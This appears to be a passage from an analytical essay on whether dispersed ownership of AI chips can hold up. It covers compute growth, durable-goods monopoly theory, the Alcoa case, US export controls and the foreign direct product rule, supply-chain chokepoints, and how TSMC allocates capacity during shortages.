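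A larger problem is that rated 8-bit performance leaves out a chip's memory and its connections to other chips, which also affect its useful output. Epoch has built a second index for agentic inference, which means running models that carry out long tasks on their own. The index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when each has 262,000 tokens (word fragments) of context already in memory and about 1,000 more to process. By this measure, capacity grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, with a 90% interval of 4.2 to 5.1, according to a Russian trade report, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). Owners who started that year with 50% and got no new chips would have ended it with 11% of the world's agentic capacity, compared with 19% of its 8-bit compute.

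The difference comes mainly from Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which supplied about 73% of agentic capacity but only half of peak compute. In Epoch's model, one GB300, a late Blackwell chip, can do the agentic work of eight previous-generation H200s. This may overstate the advantage of new chips, because the GB300 reached only about half the calculated throughput when Epoch tested the index with a real model, Kimi K3. Rubin should bring only a 2.2-fold gain per chip over the GB300, and Epoch expects growth in agentic capacity to slow. Even so, 8-bit compute probably understates how much ground an owner loses by missing a generation as good as Blackwell.

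### What if growth slows?

If growth continues as forecast, owners who cannot buy new chips will quickly lose share. In *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, Satariano, Mozur and colleagues expect about 200 million AI chips by the end of 2028, ten times their figure for August 2026. They apply Epoch's nine-month doubling time to the number of chips, but Epoch applies it to new computing capacity, which also grows as each chip becomes more powerful. A tenfold rise in compute would therefore fit the trend better than a tenfold rise in chips. In either unit, a holding that is 10% of the total today would be 1% after a tenfold rise.

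That growth depends on spending that may not last. Epoch AI expects capital spending on AI to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output, and warns that nothing guarantees rapid increases afterwards. Slower growth would help dispersed owners, but not immediately. After a year of 2.6-fold growth, that year's deliveries make up about 62% of the stock. If factories then delivered that same amount of compute every year, the stock would grow by 62% in the first year, 38% in the second and 28% in the third. Owners who started with 50% of the stock and received no new chips would still see their share fall to 31%, 22% and 18%.

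The 1.3-fold row in the table therefore describes an industry about three years after deliveries stop growing. If spending stayed flat while chips kept improving, the decline would be faster than in this example.

### Would a halt to all production hurt dispersed owners?

If an earthquake or a war stopped every chip factory, nobody's share would change once the chips already in production had reached their buyers. With no new chips, the stock shrinks only as chips are retired, so *g* equals 1 − *d*. The factor (1 − *d*)/*g* is then 1, so *s* stays constant. All owners, including the dispersed ones, would have fewer working chips each year.

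A shortage that affects all buyers equally also leaves shares unchanged. If dispersed owners hold 30% of the stock and continue to receive 30% of a much smaller supply of new chips, they keep their 30%. Dispersal erodes only under selective denial, when others keep receiving chips and the dispersed owners do not. A supplier that can stop production but cannot influence who gets the output is therefore less of a threat than its monopoly suggests. This assumes that all owners retire chips at the same rate, but a city with old chips and few technicians might lose machines faster than Google.

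Owners can also lose ground when others build faster, even if no supplier refuses them chips. In an illustration by Epoch AI, Anthropic and OpenAI together use 20% of the world's compute and quadruple it every year while the world total triples. Their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five, leaving everyone else with about 20%. They would need only 30% of new chips in the first year, but a larger share each year after that. These two companies rent most of their chips, so the illustration concerns use of compute, but the arithmetic for ownership is the same.

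### Can a smaller share still be enough?

An owner whose share of compute falls because new chips go to others loses power relative to them, but the amount of work its own machines can do need not fall. A city that can run a translation service or a medical model today can run it next year on the same chips, however many chips Google buys.

Better software can make old chips more useful. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Cheaper hardware may account for part of that, in which case an owner without new chips would not get the full benefit. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) predicts that efficiency gains in training and running models will quickly let smaller, cheaper models match today's frontier. If software alone tripled the useful work of every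 chip each year, an owner with no new chips could do nine times as much of today's work after two years.

But rivals can use the same software. If a rival's compute grows 2.6-fold a year, the combined gain from hardware and software lets it do about 61 times as much after two years, and the ratio between the two owners changes by the same amount as it would without the software improvements. Some of these improvements will favour the rival further, because they depend on features that older chips lack, such as hardware support for less precise arithmetic.

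Dispersed owners also need access to the improved models. They can download open-weight models, which trail closed ones in cyber capabilities by six to seven months, according to Epoch AI. That delay is modest, but it would grow if developers stopped publishing their weights. Owners could instead train their own models, but this gets harder every year. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the compute used to train the most notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010. At that rate, a cluster that could complete one year's training run in three months would need about a year to complete the next year's.

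Leading chips stay in use for frontier work for years. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* reports a median of 3.9 years between the release of a leading chip and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. That period starts when the chip goes on sale, so an owner who buys late gets less of it. Old chips also use more electricity for the same work. Nvidia's B200 does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 from 2020, so if electricity is the limit, an owner with A100s can do about a third as much computation as one with B200s and the same power supply.

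Whether absolute or relative power matters depends on why people wanted dispersal. If the aim is to keep anyone from taking AI away from a city or a household, absolute power matters, and a one-off distribution of chips could be enough for years. The kill-switch argument needs relative power, because a threat to switch off chips carries less weight as the owners' share shrinks.

How much bargaining power an owner loses when it stops getting new chips depends on how much spare capacity others have. Epoch AI estimates that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year while the capacity to produce them grows 3.4-fold, though its demand figures are rough. It also reports that GPU rental prices rose about 30% in early 2026. In such a tight market, withdrawing even 5% of compute could cause real disruption, and owners could meanwhile earn good money by renting out old chips. The bargaining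 power of an owner without new chips may therefore decline more slowly than its share of compute.

### Do chips already sold limit the chipmaker?

Since the 1970s, economists have studied whether a monopolist that sells a durable product has its power limited by the units customers already own. If it does, dispersed chips might restrain the companies that make new ones.

Ronald Coase, in *Durability and Monopoly* (1972), imagined a single owner of all the land in a country. After selling some plots at a high price, the owner could earn more by selling others to people who would pay slightly less, and could then repeat this. Buyers who expected these price cuts would refuse to pay the high price in the first place. Coase concluded that if the seller could cut its price quickly, competition from its own future sales would push the price down to the competitive level at once. The seller could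 avoid this by leasing the land, making a binding promise not to sell more or, with manufactured goods, making them less durable.

Jeremy Bulow's *Durable-Goods Monopolists* (1982) compares leasing with selling in a two-period model. His reasoning can be shown with a machine that lasts two years, costs nothing to make and rents for $100 a year minus $1 for each machine in use. A monopolist that leases would offer 50 machines at $50 each in both years and earn $5,000 in total.

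A monopolist that sells its machines would earn less than one that leases them. If it sold 50 machines in the first year, it would want to sell 25 more in the second, and first-year buyers would pay less because they expected the price to fall. Its best plan is to sell 40 machines at $90 in the first year and 30 more at $30 in the second, for a total of $4,500. The $90 price consists of $60 for the first year's use and $30 for the machine's value in the second. Customers end up with 70 machines, compared with 50 under leasing.

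This partly helps dispersed owners. A chipmaker that wants only profit has a reason to keep selling to anyone who will pay, and its own past sales push prices down, as Coase's theory predicts. But the extra sales also enlarge the total stock, so an owner who doesn't buy a proportionate share of the new chips loses ground faster.

Bulow's result also gives the maker of a durable machine a reason to rent it out. Customers then get computing time but not chips, as they would under most of the compute-sharing proposals. Google has mostly kept ownership of its TPUs and rented out access to them, although Epoch AI notes that the company was due to begin selling them to outside customers such as Anthropic in 2026. Governments can force such companies to sell, as the US did in 1956, when an antitrust settlement required IBM to offer its tabulating machines and computers for sale as well as for lease.

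Nvidia sells its chips, but Coase's argument may barely apply to it for now. Buyers wait for a lower price only if they expect the seller to flood the market, which Nvidia can't do while wafers, memory and packaging are in short supply. New designs also create demand from customers who already have chips, whereas the land in Coase's example was all equally good and no seller could offer a better version later.

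### What aluminium shows about old chips

The closest legal precedent is *United States v. Aluminum Company of America* (1945), the Alcoa case. Alcoa was the only American producer of new aluminium ingot, but it competed with companies that melted down scrap and sold the metal. The court had to decide whether this recycled metal limited Alcoa's power.

Alcoa's market share depended on which metal the court counted. If the court counted recycled metal and left out the ingot Alcoa used in its own factories, Alcoa had about 33% of the market. If it counted recycled metal and all of Alcoa's production, the share was about 64%. If it left out recycled metal, the share was over 90%. Judge Learned Hand wrote that 90% was enough for a monopoly, 64% was doubtful and 33% was certainly not enough.

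Hand chose the last figure. He accepted that the existing scrap limited what Alcoa could charge at any moment. But nearly all of it had begun as Alcoa's metal, so Alcoa had influenced the future supply of scrap each time it decided how much new metal to make. He reasoned that Alcoa therefore controlled the competition from scrap over a period of years. Dispersed chips have a similar origin, because suppliers' past decisions about output and allocation determine who holds them today.

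Later economists tested this reasoning with models. *Alcoa Revisited* (Darius Gaskins, 1974) models a producer that knows others will sell its metal as scrap. At first the producer charges more than an ordinary monopolist would, because metal it doesn't sell now can't compete with it later. The price falls as scrap accumulates. But if demand keeps growing, the supply of scrap never catches up, and the producer keeps much of its market power.

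Peter Swan reached a similar conclusion in *Alcoa: The Influence of Recycling on Monopoly Power* (1980), which modelled recycling as a competitive industry. He found that independent recyclers would push Alcoa's price only slightly below the monopoly level, leaving it well above cost. Both studies broadly support Hand.

Scrap was such a weak restraint because aluminium use was growing, and chips have grown far faster. If use of a metal grows by 5% a year and all of it comes back as scrap after 20 years, scrap can supply at most 38% of current use, because use has grown 2.65-fold in the meantime. Compute grows by about that much, 2.6-fold, in a single year. Owners cut off from new chips would therefore hold at most 38% of the stock after one year and 15% after two, even if they bought every chip that exists today. Buying second-hand chips can delay their decline, but it cannot replace access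 to new ones while growth is anywhere near this rate.

Chips also differ from aluminium in ways that the growth rate does not capture. Recycled aluminium can do much the same work as new metal, but an old chip keeps its original memory and uses more electricity than a new one for the same work. However, the metal in an aircraft wing competes with new metal only when someone scraps the aircraft, while a working chip competes with new chips whenever it runs. Old chips therefore restrain chipmakers sooner than scrap restrained Alcoa, but for less time.

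The models also leave out the danger that most concerns dispersed owners, which is that a supplier might give up a sale to weaken a particular owner, either on a government's orders or because it wanted the computing power for itself. Gaskins and Swan studied a producer that wanted profit and charged every customer the same price. It had no reason to prefer one buyer to another, and a customer it turned away could buy the same metal from a dealer. A supplier trying to weaken a particular owner would need some way to stop other customers from reselling to that owner.

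## Which supplier could cut off a particular owner, and who could order it to?

To keep chips from a particular owner, a supplier has to know who the owner is, refuse the order and stop other customers from reselling to that owner. Most companies with the largest market shares cannot do this alone. ASML could halt production of every leading-edge chip, but it can't tell which chips would have gone to a co-operative. A server dealer knows its customer's name and address, but the customer can go to another dealer. A government can overcome these limits by making a chipmaker's exports conditional on who receives the finished chips, as the United States already does for some buyers.

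### Which suppliers know the owners?

Since an equal shortage leaves everyone's share of compute unchanged, a supplier threatens the dispersed owners' share only if it can choose between buyers.

| Supplier | Whom it can identify | What it can withhold | What it needs in order to target one group |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASML | Foundries and memory makers | EUV machines, spare parts, servicing | A promise from each foundry about whose chips it will make |
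| SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Accelerator designers and packagers | Memory stacks | The designer's sales records and a limit on resale |
| TSMC | Companies that design chips | Wafers and packaging | The same, unless the owner designs its own chips |
| Nvidia, AMD | Server makers, cloud companies, large direct buyers | Accelerators, software updates, support | Sales records from server makers and dealers, and a limit on resale |
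| Server makers and dealers | The buyer and the delivery address | Servers, repairs, replacement parts | The agreement of rival dealers |
| Cloud companies | Account holders | Rented computing time | Nothing more, though the customer may find another cloud |

TSMC knows which wafers are for Google's TPUs, so it could single out Google more easily than it could single out a city that buys a few Nvidia servers through a dealer. But TSMC would lose a great deal of money by cutting off Google, while Nvidia would lose almost nothing by refusing to supply the city. Companies far up the supply chain have trouble identifying small owners, but a supplier that can identify them would lose little money by cutting them off.

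Cloud companies can cut off a customer faster than other suppliers can. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, says companies exercise private governance when they set contract terms, including rules for suspending accounts, that customers can hardly negotiate. He considers the risk to people's rights greatest when a service is important, its provider is hard to replace, the provider's decisions are opaque and customers have no effective way to challenge them. A city that owns its machine can't lose it through a suspended cloud account, but its relationship with Nvidia may meet all four conditions when it wants the next generation of chips.

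A buyer refused by one seller can still try a second-hand dealer or ask another company to buy for it. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, point out that sellers can deny people chips because chips are physical objects, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy. But exclusion lasts only if someone knows where the chips go after the first sale. The paper discusses an international registry of AI chips as one possible policy, and lists the centralisation of power among the risks of governing AI through compute.

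A dispersal programme might also need a registry to check that its holders had not all sold their chips to the same buyer, but a hostile government could use those records to find every holder.

### How the US foreign direct product rule works

States usually control who receives a product through export licences. The seller tells the government who will use the goods and for what, and the government can refuse or set conditions, such as a ban on resale. States normally license only goods that leave their own territory, so the US would have little say over a chip shipped directly from Taiwan to Brazil. But the foreign direct product rule extends US licensing to goods made abroad with American technology.

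Suppose a co-operative in Brazil orders servers containing accelerators made by TSMC. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that controls exports, explains in *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* how to decide whether US rules cover the chips and whether the sale needs a licence.

1. **US contents.** US rules cover goods in the United States, US-origin goods anywhere, and foreign goods that contain enough controlled US parts. For most destinations, "enough" means more than 25% of the product's value. For a few, such as Iran and North Korea, it means more than 10%.
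2. **US technology in production.** A foreign-made chip with no US parts can still pass this test in either of two ways. It may be the direct product of specified US technology or software, or it may come from a factory whose essential equipment is itself a direct product of such technology. The equipment can come from any country.
3. **Type of product.** The rule for advanced computing applies only to listed items, which include high-performance AI chips and computers that contain them.
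4. **Destination.** The seller must have "knowledge" that the chips are going to a place the rule covers. Since January 2025 the text has said "any location worldwide".
5. **Licence.** A product can fall under US rules without needing a licence. Other parts of the regulations say which destinations, uses and users require one.

The production test brings nearly every advanced chip under the foreign-direct product rules. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, essential equipment includes the machines that test chips. One such machine on a production line can be enough to subject a chip to the rules, whatever share of the chip's value it accounts for.

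The fifth step does not currently affect the Brazilian co-operative. In May 2025 BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide licence requirement from the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule. BIS now enforces it only for particular groups of countries, as quoted in Squire Patton Boggs' *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE*, and for companies with headquarters in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

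However, *Foreign Direct Product Rule (FDPR) Explained* (Hamamoto, 2026), a check of the regulations for a Japanese compliance company, found that the worldwide wording was still in them in October 2026. In July, the head of BIS told Congress that the administration no longer planned to replace the AI Diffusion Rule and would write other rules instead, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). BIS might therefore be able to require a licence for the Brazilian order by changing its enforcement policy, without drafting a new rule.

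The knowledge test makes companies ask about customers they would otherwise never hear of. Hamamoto explains that it covers what a seller had reason to know as well as what it did know. When a foundry or packaging company wants to export an advanced logic chip, BIS presumes that the chip is for a data centre, so the company cannot defend itself by saying it didn't ask. Suppliers can also give their customers an optional certificate warning that a product would fall under US rules if it later went to certain destinations or users. This lets each company pass the condition to the next one in the chain.

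These rules govern exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries, so they do not cover a sale by a dealer in Ohio to a university in Ohio. The US government would need a different law or the sellers' co-operation to deny chips to dispersed owners in the United States.

### Picking targets by place, parent company or name

The simplest approach is to target a country, which affects every owner there, large or small. Targeting companies by headquarters is more selective. BIS confirmed in May 2026 that companies based in an arms-embargoed country or Macau need a licence for advanced chips anywhere outside the United States, as do subsidiaries whose ultimate parent is based there, according to Mondaq's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*. A Chinese company's data centre in Malaysia therefore needs a licence for these chips,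 while a nearby data centre with a different owner may not.

BIS can also target specific organisations. Its Entity List contains foreign organisations that face extra licence requirements, and a footnote beside an entry can extend those requirements to foreign-made products. BIS used such footnotes against Huawei in 2020 and against 28 Chinese organisations involved in advanced computing in 2022. Under both footnotes, a supplier may need a licence if the listed organisation is the buyer, an intermediary or the final user. The product doesn't have to be an advanced chip, and Hamamoto notes that one $300 million settlement concerned hard disk drives.

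A listed organisation might try to buy through a subsidiary. In September 2025 BIS extended some of these rules to foreign companies at least half owned by listed organisations, but then suspended the change until 9 November 2026. The US and Chinese governments have announced a longer suspension, until January 2027.

A government can restrict sales to thousands of small owners by listing the buyers it approves and requiring a licence for everyone else. Listing the restricted owners by name instead would be slow, and new ones could form faster than officials could add them. BIS adopted an approved list for the United Arab Emirates in July 2026. Advanced chips sent there still need a licence unless the recipient and all the end users are on it, according to Baker McKenzie.

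Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status* describes three classes of approved recipient: UAE government agencies (excluding state-owned corporations), UAE companies that BIS approves, and certain American AI companies and their subsidiaries. BIS had named only two commercial UAE companies, G42 and its subsidiary Core42, according to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE*.

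A university or small firm in Abu Dhabi can ask BIS for approval or apply for a licence, and Baker McKenzie reports that BIS promised to look favourably on applications for companies based in the country. The list therefore does not ban small owners, but it shows how a state could deny chips to a large, scattered group by approving only others, without identifying any of the group's members. It also favours large companies, because a form takes as much work to complete for ten chips as for ten thousand.

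Approval can come with conditions. Some of the listed companies will lose their eligibility if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by 10 April 2027, according to Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026).

### How dependence becomes power

Albert Hirschman's *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), which examined Nazi Germany's trade with its smaller neighbours, explained why such demands work. Any government can interrupt its trade with another country, which gives it influence if the other country would suffer more from the interruption. In 1938 Germany accounted for more than half of Bulgaria's trade, while Bulgaria accounted for less than 2% of Germany's. Hirschman argued that the weaker country is more dependent when it gains more from the trade and when another partner is harder to find.

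A city that buys all its accelerators from Nvidia depends on a supplier that hardly depends on it, and the imbalance is even greater than in Bulgaria's case. The city may account for only a hundred-thousandth of Nvidia's revenue.

Germany traded with Bulgaria directly, but the United States doesn't manufacture most of the chips it controls. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains how a state can gain power from trade between other countries. Global networks tend to run through a few hubs, and a state with legal authority over a hub can deny others the use of it (the chokepoint effect) or collect information about everyone who uses it (the panopticon effect).

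One of their main examples is SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT records to trace terrorist finance. In 2012, under American and European pressure, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks. Iran was easy to identify, but cutting off scattered chip owners would need better information. Licence applications and supplier certificates provide some of it, so the panopticon effect can make the chokepoint effect more precise.

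Christopher Clayton, Matteo Maggiori and Jesse Schreger model this kind of power formally in *A Framework for Geoeconomics* (2026). In their model, a dominant state co-ordinates threats by several suppliers and demands something in return for not carrying them out. If an owner's business is worth *V* with access to its suppliers and *V*₀ without it, the owner will accept any demand that costs less than *V* − *V*₀. The state could therefore use the threat to make owners report what they run, or install a switch that someone else controls, and may never need to cut anyone off.

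The model also shows when co-ordination between suppliers adds power. Suppose an owner's business is worth 100 if it can buy from both Nvidia and AMD, 90 if it can buy from only one of them, and nothing if it can buy from neither. Either company acting alone can demand at most 10, the loss it can impose by refusing to sell. A state that directs both can demand up to 100. A second supplier therefore protects the owner from the first, but not from a government that can give orders to both, and Nvidia, AMD and Google are all American.

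Memory and processor dies are different because an accelerator needs both. If the owner's business is worth nothing when either is missing, whoever controls one of them can impose the full loss of 100, and a government gains nothing by co-ordinating the two suppliers. Extra production steps therefore give more parties the power to cut the owner off, while adding independent suppliers at the same step removes that power.

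### Do suppliers and governments check one another?

One reply to the supply objection is that no company or country controls the whole chain, so each has reason to fear retaliation from the rest. The dependence is real:

| Country | What it can withhold | What it needs from others |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Accelerator designs, design software, chipmaking equipment, light sources for EUV machines | Taiwanese fabrication, Dutch lithography, Korean memory |
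| Netherlands | ASML's machines | American light sources, German optics, Asian customers |
| Taiwan | TSMC's wafers and packaging | Dutch, American and Japanese equipment, Japanese chemicals |
| South Korea | HBM from SK Hynix and Samsung | EUV machines, Japanese chemicals, Taiwanese packaging |
| Japan | Light-sensitive films, coating machines, other materials | Foreign chipmakers to buy them |
| China | Gallium, tungsten, processed rare earths | Leading-edge chips and the equipment to make them |

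The companies are just as dependent on one another. ASML needs TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix to buy its machines, and none of the three could expand leading-edge production without ASML. TSMC needs memory to complete the accelerators it packages, and SK Hynix needs TSMC to package its memory with processors and to make the bottom layer of its HBM4 stacks.

This dependence is a good defence against monopoly, because anyone who wanted all the world's new accelerators would need the co-operation of every essential supplier and government. But a single refusal can be enough to deny them to one owner. Suppose five parties must each agree, and they decide independently. If each has a 10% chance of helping a would-be monopolist, the chance that all five help is 0.1⁵, or 0.001%. If each has a 10% chance of blocking a particular owner, that owner has a 0.9⁵, or 59%, chance of getting its chips. The owner's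 real odds are better because some of the five can't identify it, but adding parties with a veto doesn't make its supply any safer.

The threat of retaliation also protects mainly those who have something to withhold. In July 2019, during a dispute over wartime labour, Japan began requiring individual licences for three chipmaking materials bound for South Korea. Samsung and SK Hynix kept their factories running, South Korea paid for alternative sources, and Japan lifted the restrictions in 2023. A town that lost access to Nvidia's chips couldn't pay for an alternative. TSMC might resist an American order to stop serving Apple, but it has no reason to risk its supply of American equipment to keep serving one small co-operative.

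China has the strongest means of retaliating against the United States. Akimitsu reports that it produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium and processes 90% of the world's rare earths. China began requiring licenses for gallium exports in 2023 and banned sales to the United States in 2024, and the price outside China then rose sharply. Akimitsu treats gallium as the extreme case of an AI chokepoint, though processor dies are mostly silicon, so a shortage would probably affect accelerators through the power and optical components around them.

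China's hold on gallium may also weaken the more China exploits it. Gallium is a by-product of aluminium refining, and Western refineries handle about a third of the world's alumina but recover almost none of the gallium in it. Akimitsu cites an assessment that existing bauxite and zinc processing could yield five times current gallium production if refiners installed recovery equipment, and companies in at least six countries have announced projects since 2023. Buyers of tungsten and rare earths have no comparable remedy, because processing is concentrated and the substitutes perform much worse.

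China could not use any of these minerals to single out a dispersed owner, because a mineral shortage affects whole factories or countries. To target individual owners, it would need rules on finished products, like the American ones. In October 2025 it announced such rules for foreign goods made with Chinese rare earths, including a separate review for advanced chips, and suspended them a month later.

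*Out of Control*, an article in the Chicago Journal of International Law, warned of consequences like these. It contrasts the narrow American export rules of 1959 to 2019 with the broad current ones, which it says risk retaliation and make other countries reluctant to rely on US technology. If foreign manufacturers replaced American technology, the foreign direct product rule would cover fewer chips. That is still a distant prospect for the most advanced chips, because ASML's light sources come from California.

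### What happens when governments agree?

The United States gives its allies an incentive to adopt similar controls. One US rule normally covers chipmaking equipment however little US content it has, unless the exporting country has put that equipment on its own control list. An ally can therefore restrict the equipment itself or leave the United States to do it. Hamamoto counts 33 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, whose companies are exempt from certain US licence requirements when they ship such equipment from those countries. Japan put advanced chipmaking equipment on its own control list in July 2023.

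Exemptions of this kind let allies control their own exports, so they could in principle refuse to follow a future American campaign. But the rule for advanced AI chips has no exemption for shipments from Japan. An ally that wanted to keep supplying a blocked owner would have to defy US law or persuade Washington to grant a licence.

Having several suppliers protects an owner much less if the suppliers' governments act together. Two of the three HBM makers are South Korean and one is American. Suppose each had a 50% chance of joining a campaign against some group of owners. If they decided independently, the chance that all three would refuse to supply those owners would be one in eight. If the South Korean and US governments made one joint decision for all three, with the same odds, the chance would be one in two. That is four times as high, with the same number of suppliers and the same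 market shares.

Disagreement between governments can also hurt dispersed owners. If each government blocked owners it regarded as too close to a rival, a co-operative with members in several countries could be blocked by all of these governments. Dispersed owners are safest when governments disagree about whom to deny but still let one another's customers buy.

### Is a lost input worse than a higher price?

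Akimitsu argues that buyers should fear losing a rare mineral more than paying extra for it. He bases this on the input's share of a product's total cost, which he calls *θ*. For a small price change, the percentage rise in the product's cost equals *θ* times the percentage rise in the input's price. If gallium made up 0.1% of a chip's cost, a tenfold price increase would add 0.9% to that cost. But if the manufacturer couldn't get gallium at any price, it couldn't make the chip.

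This is convincing for minerals and EUV machines, but it doesn't apply to buyers of finished accelerators. Akimitsu cites an Epoch AI estimate that servers account for 60% of the total cost of owning a one-gigawatt AI data centre. If dispersed owners had similar costs, a 50% rise in server prices would raise their total costs by 30%, and a fixed budget would buy only 77% as much compute. This follows from Akimitsu's own equation, since he applies the lost-input argument only where the cost share is small.

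An owner's share depends on whether others pay the same price. Suppose dispersed owners were on course to receive 20% of new chips, but suppliers charged them 50% more for servers than they charged hyperscalers. If nobody's budget changed and the hyperscalers bought the same number as before, the dispersed owners would receive about 16% of new chips, and their share of the world's stock would gradually move towards that figure. If suppliers refused to sell to them at all, their share would fall towards zero, so losing access is still far worse than paying more.

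A price rise that applies to everyone can also shift chips towards hyperscalers if they can raise their budgets and a city cannot. A supplier that didn't want to refuse the city openly could quote it a price too high for it to buy at all.

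## Who gets chips when there are not enough?

In the shortages of 2023–2026, suppliers mostly favoured customers who could order years ahead, pay early and buy in bulk. Few cities or co-operatives can do any of that, so suppliers can end up serving them last without intending any harm. But smaller buyers did get chips. Nearly half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue came from customers other than the five hyperscalers, and one of those customers, the cloud company CoreWeave, grew faster than the world's stock of compute.

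### How suppliers choose between orders

TSMC has raised its prices, but not by enough to reduce demand to what it can supply, so it has to choose among customers who would all pay its price. TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight, prices seen rising 15% in second half* (2026) reports the increase expected for late 2026, and TechSpot's *Wafer prices may climb up to 20% next year* (2026) describes notices to Taiwanese chip designers of further foundry increases in 2027. Yet Wang reported that Wei, TSMC's chief executive, said in June that "customer demand has outstripped what we can supply".

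Chip allocation starts with forecasts. Customers tell TSMC each year how many wafers they expect to need, and TSMC plans production around their answers, according to TechSpot. Customers can exaggerate their forecasts without penalty, and TSMC had idle production lines when demand for electronics fell after the pandemic. Suppliers therefore look for firmer commitments. A long-term agreement binds both sides for several years, often within a set price range. A customer can also reserve part of a production line for a period, or prepay for chips before the factory makes them. A supplier may also serve established customers first because it knows how reliable their forecasts are.

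Prepayment is already common. TSMC held NT$234 billion (roughly $7 billion) of customers' advance payments at the end of June 2026, according to 张. In November, unnamed industry insiders told Taiwan's *Commercial Times* that TSMC also sets a credit limit for each customer, based on its balance sheet and prospects. They said customers must pay cash for any amount above the limit, and some must prepay to keep their capacity. TSMC had not confirmed this, according to Faisal's *TSMC Says AI Chip Orders Haven't Budged* (2026).

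If the reports are right, these terms would be hardest on small chip designers. TSMC wants payment when the wafers are finished, but the designer gets its money only after packaging and delivery. A designer that orders $100 million of wafers would have to cover the full amount for at least the roughly two months that packaging takes. Apple could pay this from its cash reserves, but a start-up would have to borrow.

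Companies that buy the finished chips face the same pressure. Neoclouds are smaller cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, and many borrow heavily. According to broker figures that 张 cites, the net debt of four listed neoclouds is about 7.5 times their yearly earnings before interest, tax and depreciation, compared with 0.1 times for six large technology companies. Industry insiders quoted in the same report expect large AI projects to get advanced wafers first and small ones to have much more difficulty getting them.

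Wei has told investors that TSMC considers cloud companies' spending, finances and electricity supply when it plans capacity, and that it sends staff to the United States to check how far data centres have progressed. TSMC therefore knows more about the final owners of large clusters than its place in the supply chain would suggest. The checks have an ordinary commercial purpose, since chips sent to an unfinished data centre would sit unused, but they favour companies that can start building before they have any chips.

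Wei also said TSMC does not, in principle, let customers sublet or auction their capacity, although a few can work together under a mask-sharing arrangement. Under this rule, a phone maker's spare production slots return to TSMC, which decides who gets them next. A small designer might otherwise have bought them from the phone maker.

### Who got TSMC's capacity?

Buyers wait in two queues. Chip designers compete for TSMC's wafers and packaging, and then data-centre owners compete for the finished chips. A city that wants Nvidia servers is only in the second queue, but the first determines how many chips Nvidia can sell.

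Most accounts of the first queue come from anonymous sources. Liu's *TSMC Can't Make AI Chips Fast Enough* cites two people with direct knowledge of the talks, who said TSMC had refused some of the capacity requested by two of the largest AI customers, Nvidia and Broadcom, the latter of which places orders for Google's TPUs.

In *TSMC's 3nm capacity is now reserved for its biggest customers only*, Maruccia reports that much of TSMC's 3 nm capacity went to Apple and Nvidia, two of its largest and most "loyal" customers, while Intel and AMD got smaller amounts and Broadcom struggled to get more. This is a second-hand account of a DigiTimes report, apparently *TSMC prioritises AI, core clients; 3nm capacity remains constrained*, which cites chip design houses. These companies know what TSMC has given them, but they can't see one another's orders and have a reason to complain.

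Chiam and colleagues call TSMC a "kingmaker" among customers who need 3 nm wafers, and say that in 2026 it put AI ahead of phones and PCs. They give three reasons: TSMC earns more from AI chips because they are larger and need more complex packaging, AI chips have driven most of its growth, and AI companies commit to purchases years in advance.

TSMC's priorities can change. In September 2026, supply-chain sources, again unnamed, told Chen that Nvidia and Apple still dominated TSMC's advanced capacity, but that Amazon's chip unit, Annapurna, had gained more 3 nm capacity after sending more AI designs to be manufactured. If they are right, a customer can move up the queue, though one without Amazon's money might find it harder.

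Packaging followed a similar pattern. Zuhair's *NVIDIA Alone Has TSMC's Advanced Packaging Lines Booked for Several Years Ahead* cites a DigiTimes figure of 800,000–850,000 CoWoS wafers booked by Nvidia for 2026. That would be 63–67% of the 1.275 million wafers that Goldman Sachs expects TSMC to package that year, or 51–54% if TSMC averaged 130,000 a month. Nvidia would have more than half in either case, but these wafers are only planned, and the figure does not come from Nvidia or TSMC.

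Nvidia's large bookings may even help small buyers, because Nvidia sells nearly half of its output to companies other than the hyperscalers, while Google and Amazon have kept most of their own chips. If TSMC moved 100,000 packaging wafers from Nvidia to Amazon, those other companies would lose the chips from nearly half of those wafers.

In the second queue, hyperscalers pay about 5–10% less for Nvidia servers than neoclouds do, according to SemiAnalysis estimates used by Epoch AI. A neocloud with the same budget as a hyperscaler would get 5–10% fewer servers.

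Delay can do more harm than that. If the world's stock of compute grows 2.6-fold a year, a delivery that arrives six months late is a 38% smaller share of the stock than it would have been on time. Renting doesn't avoid the wait when capacity is this tight. In March 2026, Chiam and colleagues asked every neocloud they knew for a small cluster and found that other customers had already taken everything.

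### The memory shortage

The memory shortage affects buyers outside the favoured group. Phones, PCs and ordinary servers use DRAM, a type of memory. HBM is made of stacked DRAM chips, so the two compete for the same factory space. SK Hynix told investors in October 2025 that memory makers were giving HBM priority and that this was "creating constraints in the supply of general-purpose memory chips", according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix's memory chips sold out through next year upon strong demand* (2025). SK Hynix had already agreed 2026 HBM supply with its major customers.

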